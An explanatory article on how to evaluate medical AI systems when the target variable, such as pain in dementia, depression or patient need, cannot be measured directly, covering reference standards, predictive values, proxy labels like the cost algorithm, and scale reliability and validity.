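# Evaluating AI-assisted medical decisions when the relevant clinical variables cannot be measured directly

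## What cannot be measured and what is measured instead

Doctors and nurses often have to act on things they cannot measure directly, such as how much pain someone is in, whether a borderline growth is cancer, or whether a patient would have got better without the drug. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now assist with many of these decisions by scoring faces, scans and medical records or, in some cases, writing advice. To judge how good such a system is, evaluators have to compare its output with a substitute for what they want to measure, such as a questionnaire, the verdict of a group of experts or an early sign of a later outcome. Much of the skill in evaluating medical AI is choosing the substitute and knowing how far to trust it.

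Some nursing-home residents with advanced dementia can no longer say whether they are in pain. PainChek, a phone app, scores visible and behavioral signs of pain instead. A nurse points the phone at the resident's face for three seconds while the app checks for nine facial movements associated with pain, such as a lowered brow. The nurse then ticks off any of 33 other signs, such as groaning, guarding a limb or disturbed sleep, and the app adds everything up to a score between 0 and 42. A score of 7 or more counts as pain. In October 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the app to be sold in the US as an aid to trained staff, but not as a stand-alone diagnostic tool (FDA, 2025).

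Suppose the resident scores 9, which the app reports as mild pain. What would it mean for that to be right?

The app's rating of mild pain can't be checked directly against what the patient feels. According to *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* (Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff, 2025), the accepted gold standard for pain is the patient's own report, and this patient cannot give one. Researchers therefore compare the app with older scales that a nurse or researcher fills in while watching the patient. None of these scales is a gold standard either, according to *Evaluation of the Psychometric Properties of PainChek® in UK Aged Care Residents* (Babicova, Cross and colleagues, 2021), and the app's developers set its cut-offs by matching them to one of the scales, the Abbey Pain Scale. In practice, a "right" rating has come to mean something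 like "close to what the Abbey scale would have given", but the nurse wants to know how much pain the patient feels.

The choice of measure can change how much pain is found. Sampson and colleagues used three scales on 63 hospital patients with dementia, most of whom had been living at home. At rest, two older scales, PAINAD and Abbey, rated 40% and 43% of the patients as being in pain, while only 14% of 120 readings from the PainChek app reached its cut-off. The app may miss a lot of pain, or the older scales may count distress and breathlessness as pain. We can't tell which from the percentages alone. *Pain Assessment in Nursing Home Residents Living with Dementia* (Resnick, McPherson and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of pain in 13% of 156 residents by verbal report and in up to 27% by observation. The FDA requires makers of pain-assessment software like PainChek to show accuracy against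 "a relevant clinical reference standard" but doesn't specify which one.

The score can also be right in a more practical sense, if acting on it leaves the patient better off. A refined score could fail this test, and a fairly crude one could pass it if it prompted staff to look for a cause they would otherwise have overlooked. Finding out requires a trial, because comparing the score with other scales doesn't show whether using it helps patients.

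### Five kinds of unmeasured variable

Pain cannot be measured directly because only the person in pain can feel it. The reasons differ for other variables, and they determine which substitutes are available and whether waiting or a better instrument would help.

| What evaluators cannot measure | Why not | Example | Usual substitute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A latent construct | People can only infer the state from signs and answers | Pain in advanced dementia; depression | A scale, meaning a fixed set of questions or observations that add up to a score |
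| A condition without an error-free test | Every available test misses some cases or raises false alarms | Endometriosis | A panel of experts, or several tests together |
| An outcome that comes too late or too rarely | The study would end before enough events had happened | Death from a slow-growing cancer | A surrogate endpoint, such as a change in tumour size |
| The outcome under the treatment not given | A patient takes only one course at a time | Whether a treated patient would have recovered untreated | A comparison group of similar patients, ideally one formed by random assignment |
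| A model's internal variables | The numbers inside the model carry no clinical labels | Whether a model flagged a scan because of the tumour or because of a mark left by the scanner | The model's explanations, and tests that alter the input and record what happens to the output |

Evaluators can eventually observe a late outcome and check the substitute against it. They can never observe what would have happened to an individual patient under the treatment not given; a comparison group only lets them estimate an average. Internal variables present a different difficulty. An engineer who has the model's files can print every number it computes between input and output, but nobody can simply read off what those numbers mean. A hospital that rents a commercial system usually doesn't get the numbers either.

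Endometriosis, in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body, has no error-free test, for example. Training a model to find it on MRI scans requires labelled scans. Surgeons have traditionally diagnosed it by operating, sometimes with microscopic examination of the tissue they remove, but *The problem with the ‘truth’*, a paper on AI for this disease, says that both methods have known limits and that it is clinically unclear what the gold standard now is. A radiologist's reading is easier to get, but a model trained on it will at best reproduce that radiologist's opinion.

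Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, comes close to concluding that in medicine there is no truth behind the labels. The paper discusses bone-marrow samples. Doctors diagnose multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, partly from the share of plasma cells in the marrow, with 10% as a threshold, but experienced specialists disagree about which borderline cells count as plasma cells. For Gitau, a correct label is one that coheres with a professional standard, which is open to interpretation and changes over time. This seems plausible for a borderline cell, because once two specialists have described everything they see, there may be no further fact for them to disagree about. It is much less plausible for the nursing-home resident, because whether she is in pain doesn't depend on what her nurses agree on. It helps evaluators to ask early whether a hidden fact exists,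 because if it does, agreement among experts is only evidence about it, and they can all be wrong.

### The basic measures of accuracy

The standard vocabulary comes from research on diagnostic tests. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a widely used reporting guideline, sets out most of it. The *index test* is the test under evaluation, here usually the AI system. The *target condition* is the disease, state or need that the decision is about. The *reference standard* is the best available method for deciding who has the target condition, though it can be wrong. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition who test positive, and *specificity* is the share of people without it who test negative. *Prevalence* is the share of everyone tested who has the condition.

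Patients and doctors usually need to know how likely a test result is to be correct. The *positive predictive value* is the share of people with a positive result who have the condition, and the *negative predictive value* is the share of people with a negative result who don't. Both depend on the condition's prevalence, often more than people expect.

Suppose an AI system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity examines 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the condition. Assume for now that someone knows for certain which ones do.

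| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI positive | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| AI negative | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The AI finds 90 of the 100 people who are ill. It also raises a false alarm for 10% of the 900 who are well, which makes another 90. So of 180 positive results, half are false, even though the AI errs on only one patient in ten. A negative result is worth much more: 810 of 820, or 98.8%, are correct. In general,

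positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

The same AI's positive predictive value falls to about 8% at a prevalence of 1% and rises to about 86% at 40%. A worse test can even have a higher positive predictive value. *TRIAGE* (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026), a review of evaluation methods for diagnostic AI, describes a heart-disease test with only 80% sensitivity and 87.5% specificity. Its positive predictive value is 61.5%, higher than in the table above, because 20% of the people in that example have the disease.

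In the table, 90% of all answers are correct, a figure AI papers often call "accuracy". A system that declared all 1,000 patients healthy would also be 90% accurate. Accuracy becomes more misleading as the condition gets rarer, and the same problem arises when a model classifies cells instead of patients. Gitau notes that plasma cells may make up only 1 to 15% of the cells in a marrow sample. A model can therefore miss most of them and still have high accuracy.

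Sensitivity and specificity are not constants, even though their definitions don't include prevalence. Bossuyt and colleagues stress that both vary with how patients present and which tests they have already had. A study that compares obviously sick patients with healthy volunteers will make almost any test look more accurate than it is, because it leaves out the people whom doctors find hard to classify. The sensitivity in the table is also uncertain because it is based on only 100 people, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 83% to 94%.

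Most AI systems produce a score or a probability, and someone has to pick the cut-off above which a result counts as positive. Lowering the pain app's cut-off from 7 to 5 would catch more residents in pain but also raise more false alarms. A *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) at every possible cut-off. The *area under the ROC curve* equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

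Since the area depends only on ranking, it carries no information about whether the probabilities themselves are any good. That is the job of *calibration*, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a 70% risk, about 70% turn out to have the condition. If a programmer halved every probability the model produced, the area under the curve would stay exactly the same, and a doctor who treats only patients above 50% risk would stop treating anyone. (A pain score of 9 isn't a probability, so the question of calibration doesn't arise for it until someone converts it into one.)

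### A reference standard is not the truth

All of these measures assume that the columns of the table are correct. In a real study they come from the reference standard.

Suppose an AI that is never wrong assesses the same 1,000 patients, and the evaluator judges it against a panel of experts with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The panel declares 180 people ill, 90 of them mistakenly. The AI correctly clears those 90, but an evaluator who takes the panel's verdicts as the truth records them as missed cases and reports that a flawless AI has a sensitivity of 50%. The reported specificity is 98.8%, because the AI also flags the 10 sick people whom the panel overlooked, and these count as false alarms. A second AI that had learned to copy the panel, mistakes included, would score 100% on both measures. This should worry developers, because training a model on a panel's labels rewards it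 for such copying.

AI researchers usually call their labels "ground truth", but *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) recommends "reference standard" instead. "Ground truth" comes from meteorology, where it means what an observer on the ground sees directly, as opposed to what remote sensing suggests. In medicine there may be no such observer, and the label may be uncertain. The checklist also advises against "gold standard", which many people take to mean a definitive test. Bossuyt and colleagues reserve that term for a reference standard that makes no errors, which few of the conditions considered here have.

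Terminology in the field is still confused. *Simplified Artificial Intelligence Terminology for Pathologists*, a 2025 glossary, treats ground truth as a substitute for a gold standard that is too expensive to obtain, yet describes that substitute as data "assumed to be correct".

In *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, Mermel (2021) holds that when the comparison method doesn't qualify as a reference standard, authors should report only agreement with that method and avoid the words accuracy, sensitivity and specificity. Even figures officially reported as accuracy can arguably be read as agreement. In *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues (2025) describe the ordinary single-test study as one that evaluates agreement between the index test and the reference standard. Treating that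 agreement as accuracy assumes that the standard detects the patient's true state. This assumption is sometimes nearly harmless, but claims of accuracy in assessing pain in dementia depend mostly on it.

Telling readers where the labels came from helps more than renaming the labels, which doesn't improve them. Tejani and colleagues want authors to explain why they chose their reference standard, what errors it may contain, who the annotators were and how much they disagreed. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology*, a 2026 review, found that 13 of 16 guidelines include instructions to define the reference standard or describe the labelling. The current guideline for accuracy studies of AI in general is STARD-AI, set out in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025), which adds 18 new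 or modified items to the 2015 list.

### The order of the work

An evaluation roughly follows the order below. The order matters because later steps can't correct mistakes made in earlier ones. For example, a precise estimate of sensitivity is no use if the study has the wrong target.

1. Choose the quantity on which to judge the AI, and check how far it departs from what the patient needs.
2. If that quantity is a state such as pain or depression, check that the scale really measures it.
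3. Build the reference standard, often from the judgement of several experts.
4. Estimate the AI's accuracy in a way that allows for errors in the reference standard.
5. Work out which outcomes are missing because of earlier decisions about whom to test and whom to treat.
6. If the AI writes advice, decide how to score text that may have no single correct version.
7. Test whether the model reaches its answers for sound reasons, given that nobody can read those reasons off its internal variables.
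8. Choose the outcome for a trial of whether patients do better when clinicians use the system.

Few systems need all eight steps. The pain app does not need step 6 because it writes no advice, but a maker who skipped step 2 would have very little to show the nurse.

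## Choosing the quantity the AI is judged on

Before looking at any data, an evaluator should write down in one sentence what the decision-maker needs to know. The nurse with the pain app needs to know how much pain a resident is in. A hospital with a few specialist nurses to assign needs to know which patients would gain most from their attention. Hospital databases almost never record these quantities, so developers train and test the AI on something the databases do record, such as bills, diagnosis codes, test results or questionnaire scores. This substitute is the *proxy label*. The evaluator then has to ask how the proxy label differs from what the decision-maker needs to know, and for which patients it differs most.

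In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) borrow the distinction between a construct and its operationalisation from the social sciences. The *construct* is what people mean to measure, such as socioeconomic status. The *operationalisation* is the procedure that turns it into a number, such as looking up someone's income. Income is a sensible start, but it ranks a wealthy artist who earns little near the bottom. Every operationalisation rests on assumptions that can fail in this way. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms people blame on unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between the construct and its operationalisation.

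### Predicting cost to find need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the best-known medical example, a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for care-management programmes. These programmes give people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They are expensive, so hospitals wanted to enrol the patients who would benefit most. Nobody can measure that benefit directly, because no patient can both join the programme and go without it. Health systems assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and developers used the following year's medical spending as a proxy for need.

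The researchers could see the algorithm's inputs, scores and training label, as well as the patients' later health, which outsiders rarely can. Their sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict the next year's total spending. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling patients who scored above the 55th.

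The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the health of patients with equal scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at any given score.

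The gap arises because the label is spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, spending was $1,801 less per year for Black patients than for White patients, even though everyone in the sample had insurance. The researchers suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to appointments, discrimination and low trust in the health system. Whatever the reasons, an algorithm that predicts spending accurately will tend to rank a Black patient below an equally ill White patient.

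To estimate the effect on enrolment, the team simulated a fairer ranking. They swapped healthier White patients just above the threshold for sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This headline result describes an idealised algorithm, and changing the label on a real one had a smaller effect. The team trained three new models on the same data, differing only in their labels, and examined the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

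| Training label | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

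Each model does best on its own label, but none does badly on the others, and a developer could have justified choosing any of them. The share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

Doctors did little to correct the ranking. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking the ones with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

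The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same pattern. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. This reduction was calculated from stored data. In 2019 the team still only hoped to build the change into a future version, so the 84% doesn't measure what happened to patients afterwards.

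The study describes software from more than a decade ago, so its figures shouldn't be taken to describe current products. Researchers have since studied how evaluators could detect labels like this one. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) collects 63 measures of whether a model treats groups fairly. Of these, 48 compare the model's performance across groups using the recorded label, which assumes the label is appropriate. The cost algorithm would pass at least one of them, because its cost predictions were about equally well calibrated for Black and White patients.

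The other 15 measures don't use the label, and they typically check whether the model selects people from each group at similar rates. Matos and colleagues consider them more appropriate when labels may reflect unequal access to care. But a simple comparison of selection rates would have misled the evaluator here. Black patients made up 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, so the algorithm would have appeared to favour them, even though they were underserved because they were so much sicker. One of the 15, *conditional statistical parity*, compares selection rates among patients who are alike in some relevant respect. Applied to patients with the same number of illnesses, it should have exposed the problem, because the illness count contains information about health that the cost label lacks.

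### A perfect prediction of the wrong quantity

Better prediction would not have helped, as a small example shows. Suppose groups A and B have the same needs, expressed as a burden of illness between 0 and 120. In group A, each unit of burden leads to one unit of cost. Group B has worse access to care, so it incurs only 70% of that cost at the same burden. A model predicts everyone's cost perfectly, and the hospital enrols anyone with a predicted cost of at least 80.

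Members of group A qualify at a burden of 80. Members of group B qualify when 0.7 × burden reaches 80, so they need a burden of 80 / 0.7, or about 114. A patient from group B with a burden of 110 has a predicted cost of 77 and does not qualify, while a healthier patient from group A with a burden of 85 does. In general, if a group incurs *k* units of cost per unit of need, its members meet a cost threshold of *c* at a need of *c*/*k*.

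If each group has 1,000 members, with burdens spread evenly from 0 to 120, the hospital enrols about 333 people from group A and 48 from group B. The 30% shortfall in spending produces a sevenfold difference in enrolment because the threshold is near the top of the range, where a small shift excludes most of the people who would otherwise qualify. Judged against the cost label, the model still has 100% sensitivity and specificity in both groups.

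The harm comes from the difference between the groups. If both incurred 70% of the expected cost, the ranking of patients would stay the same and the hospital could lower its threshold to 56. If only group B did, the hospital could divide that group's predicted costs by 0.7, but only if it knew that number. To find it, the hospital would need a measure of illness that doesn't depend on spending, and if it had one, it could train the model on that instead.

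### Depression according to the doctor or the patient

Two obvious labels for depression are a doctor's diagnosis code and the patient's score on the PHQ-9, a nine-question symptom questionnaire that is scored from 0 to 27 and has its own errors. Developers have mostly relied on what doctors record. *Whose Truth Is Ground Truth?* (Tonge and Adams, 2026) cites a review of 19 studies that predicted or diagnosed depression from health records. Only one of them used patients' self-reports.

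In a preprint, Tonge and Adams tested how much the choice of label matters, using the records of 644,387 adults from a network of US community health centres between 2012 and 2019. They trained a simple model, a single decision tree, on each of three labels: a depression code from a provider, a PHQ-9 score of 26 or 27, and both together. The inputs were the same each time and included demographics, vital signs, other illnesses and social circumstances. They trained on 70% of the records and tested on the other 30%.

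The labels identified very different groups of patients. Only 19% of patients had a depression code, while 43% scored 10 or more on the questionnaire, the level at which guidance recommends further assessment. Even among patients who scored 26 or 27, which meant reporting nearly every symptom nearly every day, only 44.5% had a depression code.

On the test records, the areas under the ROC curve were nearly the same: 0.63 for the provider label (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.64), 0.62 for the patient label (0.57 to 0.66) and 0.63 for the combination (0.54 to 0.73). The intervals overlap, although Tonge and Adams report higher values for provider labels, and all three models are poor. Even a clear difference would not have shown which label was better, because the researchers scored each model against its own label.

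The models relied on different information for the two labels. White race, smoking and female sex were among the five most influential inputs for the provider label, but younger age and blood pressure replaced them for the patient label. An anxiety diagnosis and being unmarried were always in the top five. Tonge and Adams worry that a model trained on provider codes learns doctors' diagnostic habits, including their biases. They cite evidence that doctors are less likely to diagnose mental health problems in Black patients, which makes this plausible, but the comparison can't establish it because the labels also differ in severity. The provider label covers depression of any severity, while the patient label covers only the most extreme 1.3% of patients. Severity clearly matters, because sensitivity rose from 0.28 to 0.49 when the researchers lowered the patient cut-off to 20. A cleaner test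 would choose cut-offs so that both labels mark about the same number of patients.

### Knee pain according to the radiologist or the patient

A different label can also reveal a problem that the standard one misses. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients, even when radiologists grade the arthritis on their X-rays as equally severe. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from knee damage that the grading scale leaves out.

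In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) tried to tell these explanations apart by training a model to predict patients' reported pain directly from their X-rays. Their data covered 4,172 people and 36,369 observations, one for each knee at each visit. Black patients had severe pain 58% of the time, compared with 38% for all patients, and the average gap between Black and other patients was 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of that gap, while the model's predictions accounted for 43%.

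This is good evidence that some of the extra pain comes from the knee. The model's only input is the image, so it can reproduce only the part of the reported pain that leaves a trace there. If the whole gap came from stress, or from how different people fill in a pain questionnaire, the X-rays should not have helped explain it. However, if X-rays contain cues to a patient's race, a model could predict more pain for Black patients without detecting anything wrong in their knees. Anyone who copies this design should check that the predictions track pain among Black patients and among other patients separately.

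A developer who used the radiologists' grades as the label would have learned none of this, because even a model that matched the grades perfectly would have explained the same 9% of the gap.

### Whether validity checks would have caught the cost label

Jacobs and Wallach think that ordinary checks on a measure's validity could have exposed the problem with using cost as the label before anyone used it. One check is whether the measure contains only what belongs to the construct, and cost fails it because spending reflects access to care as well as health. Another is whether the measure correlates with a construct that it shouldn't. For this check, they note that only 18% of the patients selected were Black, which is weak evidence by itself because Black patients made up only 12% of the sample. Their best evidence comes from a third check, whether the measure predicts related facts not built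 into it, because Black and White patients with the same predicted costs differed in health.

Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues disagree in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026). They argue that a conventional validity evaluation would have cleared the model, since cost is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use. They say reviewers must also ask whether the construct is the ethically appropriate target.

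Much of this disagreement is about which construct is being tested. Cost is a good measure of the care patients use but a poor measure of the care they need, so it passes a validity check only when the construct is care used. An evaluator who has written "need" in the opening sentence can therefore reject cost for lack of validity alone.

Adebamowo and colleagues do have a point, though, about what evaluators did at the time. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. Even a check against need can miss the problem if it pools everyone. In the example of groups A and B, the correlation between burden and cost across all 2,000 people is 0.94, which most evaluators would consider very good. The fault appears only when evaluators split the sample by group. Someone has to decide which groups to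 compare, usually because they suspect that access to care differs between them.

Validity checks also can't determine what the programme's goal should be. That ethical judgement has to come first, because it determines what the checks test for. Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice of total cost as the label reasonable, because the programme existed partly to save money. Whether the extra nurses should go to the costliest patients or the sickest depends on what the programme is for, and someone has to decide that and defend the decision. But even a hospital that cares only about savings should have doubted this label, because care-management programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, so avoidable cost fits that goal better. The model trained on avoidable cost put about 50% more Black patients in the top group than the model trained on total cost.

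### Checks to run on a proxy label

The first step is to compare several candidate labels. The evaluator trains the same model on each one, scores every version against every label, and lists the patients who fall above the cut-off each time. If accuracy barely changes but the list of patients changes a lot, the evaluator has to choose the label on other grounds. A hospital that can't retrain a commercial model can still score it against each label. If the records contain only one usable label, such as spending, the maker should say the system "predicts spending", not that it "identifies need". Adebamowo and colleagues recommend narrowing the claim in this way when the data can support a weaker one.

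Evaluators can then compare groups of patients with similar AI scores. They choose a measure of health that played no part in the label, such as blood pressure, sort patients into bands by score, and compare the groups on that measure within each band, especially near the cut-off. The groups can be defined by race, or by insurance, language or distance from a clinic, which can also affect access to care. This check needs a lot of data. The cost study had nearly 50,000 patients, but only about 500 patient-years from Black patients above the automatic threshold. The comparison measure can also be biased in the same way as the label. People who rarely see a doctor receive few diagnoses, so a count of chronic conditions may understate how ill they are. Laboratory results help, but they exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the tests.

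Finally, evaluators need to know who or what generated each label. A depression code exists only if the patient came in, mentioned the symptoms and saw a doctor who recognised them and recorded the diagnosis. Some patients are missed at each step, so a missing code may only mean that nobody asked about symptoms. For labels that people assign by judgement, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by difficult cases, by a labeller's lasting tendencies, and by passing lapses from tiredness or distraction. Having the same person label a case twice can reveal lapses, and having someone else label it can reveal tendencies that the two don't share. Neither check will reveal a mistake that every labeller makes, such as grading knees on a scale that omits some sources of pain.

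## Checking a scale for pain, depression or another hidden state

When an AI's label comes from a questionnaire or a pain scale, evaluators have to check the scale before they can interpret the AI's results. Nobody has a more accurate instrument for pain or depression to check it against, as they would for a thermometer, so psychologists look at whether the scores vary as the hidden state should. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out this approach in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Researchers write down what they believe about the state, for example that pain gets worse when someone moves a broken hip and eases after a painkiller. They use each belief to make a prediction about the scores, and each correct prediction gives them more reason to trust the scale.

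A failed prediction is harder to interpret. If scores don't fall after a painkiller, the scale may measure pain poorly, or the drug may not have worked. Researchers who like the scale can blame the drug, so they should commit to their predictions before they see the data.

### The properties of a good scale

COSMIN, an international initiative on choosing health measures, has turned this approach into a list of properties, with a pass mark for most of them. Lu, Dun and colleagues (2026) applied the list to depression questionnaires in their review, *Patient-Reported Outcome Measures for Depressive Symptoms in Adults with Spinal Cord Injury*.

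| Property | What evaluators check | Criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content validity | Whether the items are relevant, cover the whole construct and make sense to patients | Judgement, backed by studies with patients |
| Structural validity | Whether items that add up to one score measure one thing | A statistical model with one underlying variable fits the answers |
| Internal consistency | Whether the items rise and fall together | Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.70, once the structure is sound |
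| Reliability | Whether repeated measurements of an unchanged patient agree | A reliability coefficient of at least 0.70 |
| Measurement error | How far a score can move by chance | Smaller than the smallest change that matters to patients |
| Criterion validity | Whether the score agrees with a reasonable gold standard, if one exists | A correlation or area under the ROC curve of at least 0.70 |
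| Construct validity | Whether the score relates to other measures as expected | Results match explicit hypotheses |
| Responsiveness | Whether the score changes when the state does | Results match explicit hypotheses |
| Measurement invariance | Whether equally ill people from different groups get equal scores | No important differences between groups |

Evidence may support a scale for one use but not another. In people with spinal cord injuries, Lu and colleagues found enough evidence to use the English PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire, to find likely cases. They did not find enough to use its total score as a measure of severity, because the nine items didn't clearly measure one thing. An AI developer could therefore defend a claim that a model predicts a positive screen in these patients, but not that it tracks the severity of their depression. None of the 27 questionnaires,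 short forms and subscales in the review had enough evidence for all three of screening, measuring severity and tracking change, and evidence on measurement error and responsiveness was scarce. However, COSMIN recommends a scale only when high-certainty evidence supports every relevant property, so a scale without a recommendation may still be good.

### Random error and what it limits

Classical test theory, the oldest model of a scale score, starts from one equation:

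observed score = true score + error.

The *true score* is the average a patient would get over many measurements in the same state. The error is whatever moves a single measurement away from that average, such as a nurse missing a groan. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the two variances add up, and *reliability* is the share that comes from the true scores:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors).

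The term "true score" is misleading. If a pain scale always counts breathlessness as pain, that error is part of the true score, and the scale can still be perfectly reliable.

To estimate reliability, researchers measure the same patients twice, or have two people rate them at the same time, and calculate an intraclass correlation coefficient. Sampson and colleagues had two observers use the pain app PainChek on the same hospital patients at rest and found a coefficient of 0.69. Scores had a standard deviation of 3.3, so the typical error in one reading was 3.3 × √(1 − 0.69), or about 1.8 points. About 95% of readings should fall within 3.6 points of the true score.

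The nursing-home resident who scored 9 could therefore have a true score from about 5 to 13, or from "no pain" to "moderate pain". A change between two readings includes the error of both, so it has to exceed about 5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A nurse who gives a painkiller and sees the score drop from 9 to 5 can't be confident that the resident's pain has changed. These figures come from London wards where observers didn't know the patients, and errors may be smaller when the same nurse takes both readings.

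Reliability also depends on how much the patients in the sample differ from one another. If the spread in true scores were halved and the errors stayed the same, the coefficient in this example would fall from 0.69 to about 0.36. A developer who tests a scale on a mixture of comfortable patients and patients in agony will therefore report a higher coefficient than the scale would have on a ward of similar patients.

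Unreliable scores put a ceiling on how well two measures can correlate:

observed correlation = correlation between true scores × √(reliability of A × reliability of B).

Suppose a depression questionnaire has a reliability of 0.80 and an AI's score has a reliability of 0.90. Even if their true scores match perfectly, the observed correlation will be about √0.72, or 0.85. An observed correlation of 0.80 therefore leaves little room for improvement. If the correlation is 0.95, the developer should look for a mistake, because a value above 0.85 usually means that the two measures share errors.

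That may have happened with PainChek. In an American study (described later in this section), the app's reliability was 0.73 and that of the Abbey Pain Scale, an older observer scale, was 0.59. These figures put the ceiling for the correlation between the two scales at about 0.66, but Sampson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 in London. The comparison is rough because the patients were different and the London estimate has a wide interval (0.63 to 0.85). But the same researcher filled in both scales in London, so anything they overlooked would have lowered both scores.

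Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of internal consistency, needs even more care because it rises with the number of items as well as with how closely they are related. Sampson and colleagues report a seemingly respectable alpha of 0.755 for PainChek's 42 items at rest, but with that many items, an average correlation between items of only about 0.07 is enough to produce it. COSMIN therefore gives no credit for alpha until researchers have shown that the items measure one thing.

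### How single items behave

A total score treats every item alike, but a positive answer about tiredness usually means less than one about hopelessness. *Item response models* describe each item separately. The two-parameter model gives the probability that a person says yes to an item:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the person's hidden state, on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The *difficulty*, b, is the level of θ at which half of people say yes. The *discrimination*, a, sets how steeply the probability of a yes rises around that point. The table uses invented values for two items.

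| Level of depression (θ) | "I feel low most days" (a = 2, b = 1) | "I feel tired most days" (a = 1, b = 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (average) | 12% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 73% |
| 2 | 88% | 88% |

The item about low mood separates people better because its probability rises from 12% to 88%, while the other item's rises from 50% to 88% over the same range. The PHQ-9 offers four answers per question, so it needs an extended model with a separate b for each step up from one answer to the next.

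These models also allow an exact definition of unfairness between groups. An item shows *differential item functioning* when people with the same θ answer it differently because of their group. For example, a spinal cord injury can cause tiredness, poor sleep and slowed movement in someone who isn't depressed. If the injury lowers b for the tiredness item from 0 to −1, an injured person of average mood has a 73% chance of saying yes, compared with 50% for an uninjured person of the same mood. Several such items can raise someone's total score above a cut-off. An AI trained on the totals would then learn that the injury itself predicts depression.

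Lu and colleagues warn that removing the bodily symptoms narrows the construct and can make the scale miss people whose depression shows up mainly in the body.

Researchers look for the problem by matching people from two groups on their other answers and comparing how they answer the suspect item. This works when a few items are biased. If every item is biased in the same direction, the matching is biased too and the comparison shows no problem. The method would miss an injury that raised all nine answers equally, and only a measure from outside the questionnaire could reveal the injury's effect.

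### Where the PHQ-9's accuracy figures come from

The PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, can be checked against a diagnostic interview that determines who meets the definition of major depression. Each of the questionnaire's nine questions covers one symptom from the psychiatric diagnostic manual, and people rate how often it has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The standard cut-off of 10 comes from the first study of the questionnaire, which included only 41 people with major depression.

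Papers often report a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.86 for the cut-off. For example, *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product* (Defillo, Grassi and colleagues, 2025) attributes these figures to a meta-analysis of about 44,500 people. The meta-analysis of that size, *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021), pooled 44,503 people and found 0.85 for both.

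*The Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) Algorithm for Screening* by Chen He and colleagues (2020), which covers 16,688 people, gives the figures 0.88 and 0.86 with the same confidence intervals. The team was mainly testing a different scoring rule and recalculated the cut-off's accuracy for comparison. A year earlier, they had reported almost identical figures, 0.88 and 0.85, in *Accuracy of Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) for screening to detect major depression* (Levis, Benedetti and Thombs, 2019).

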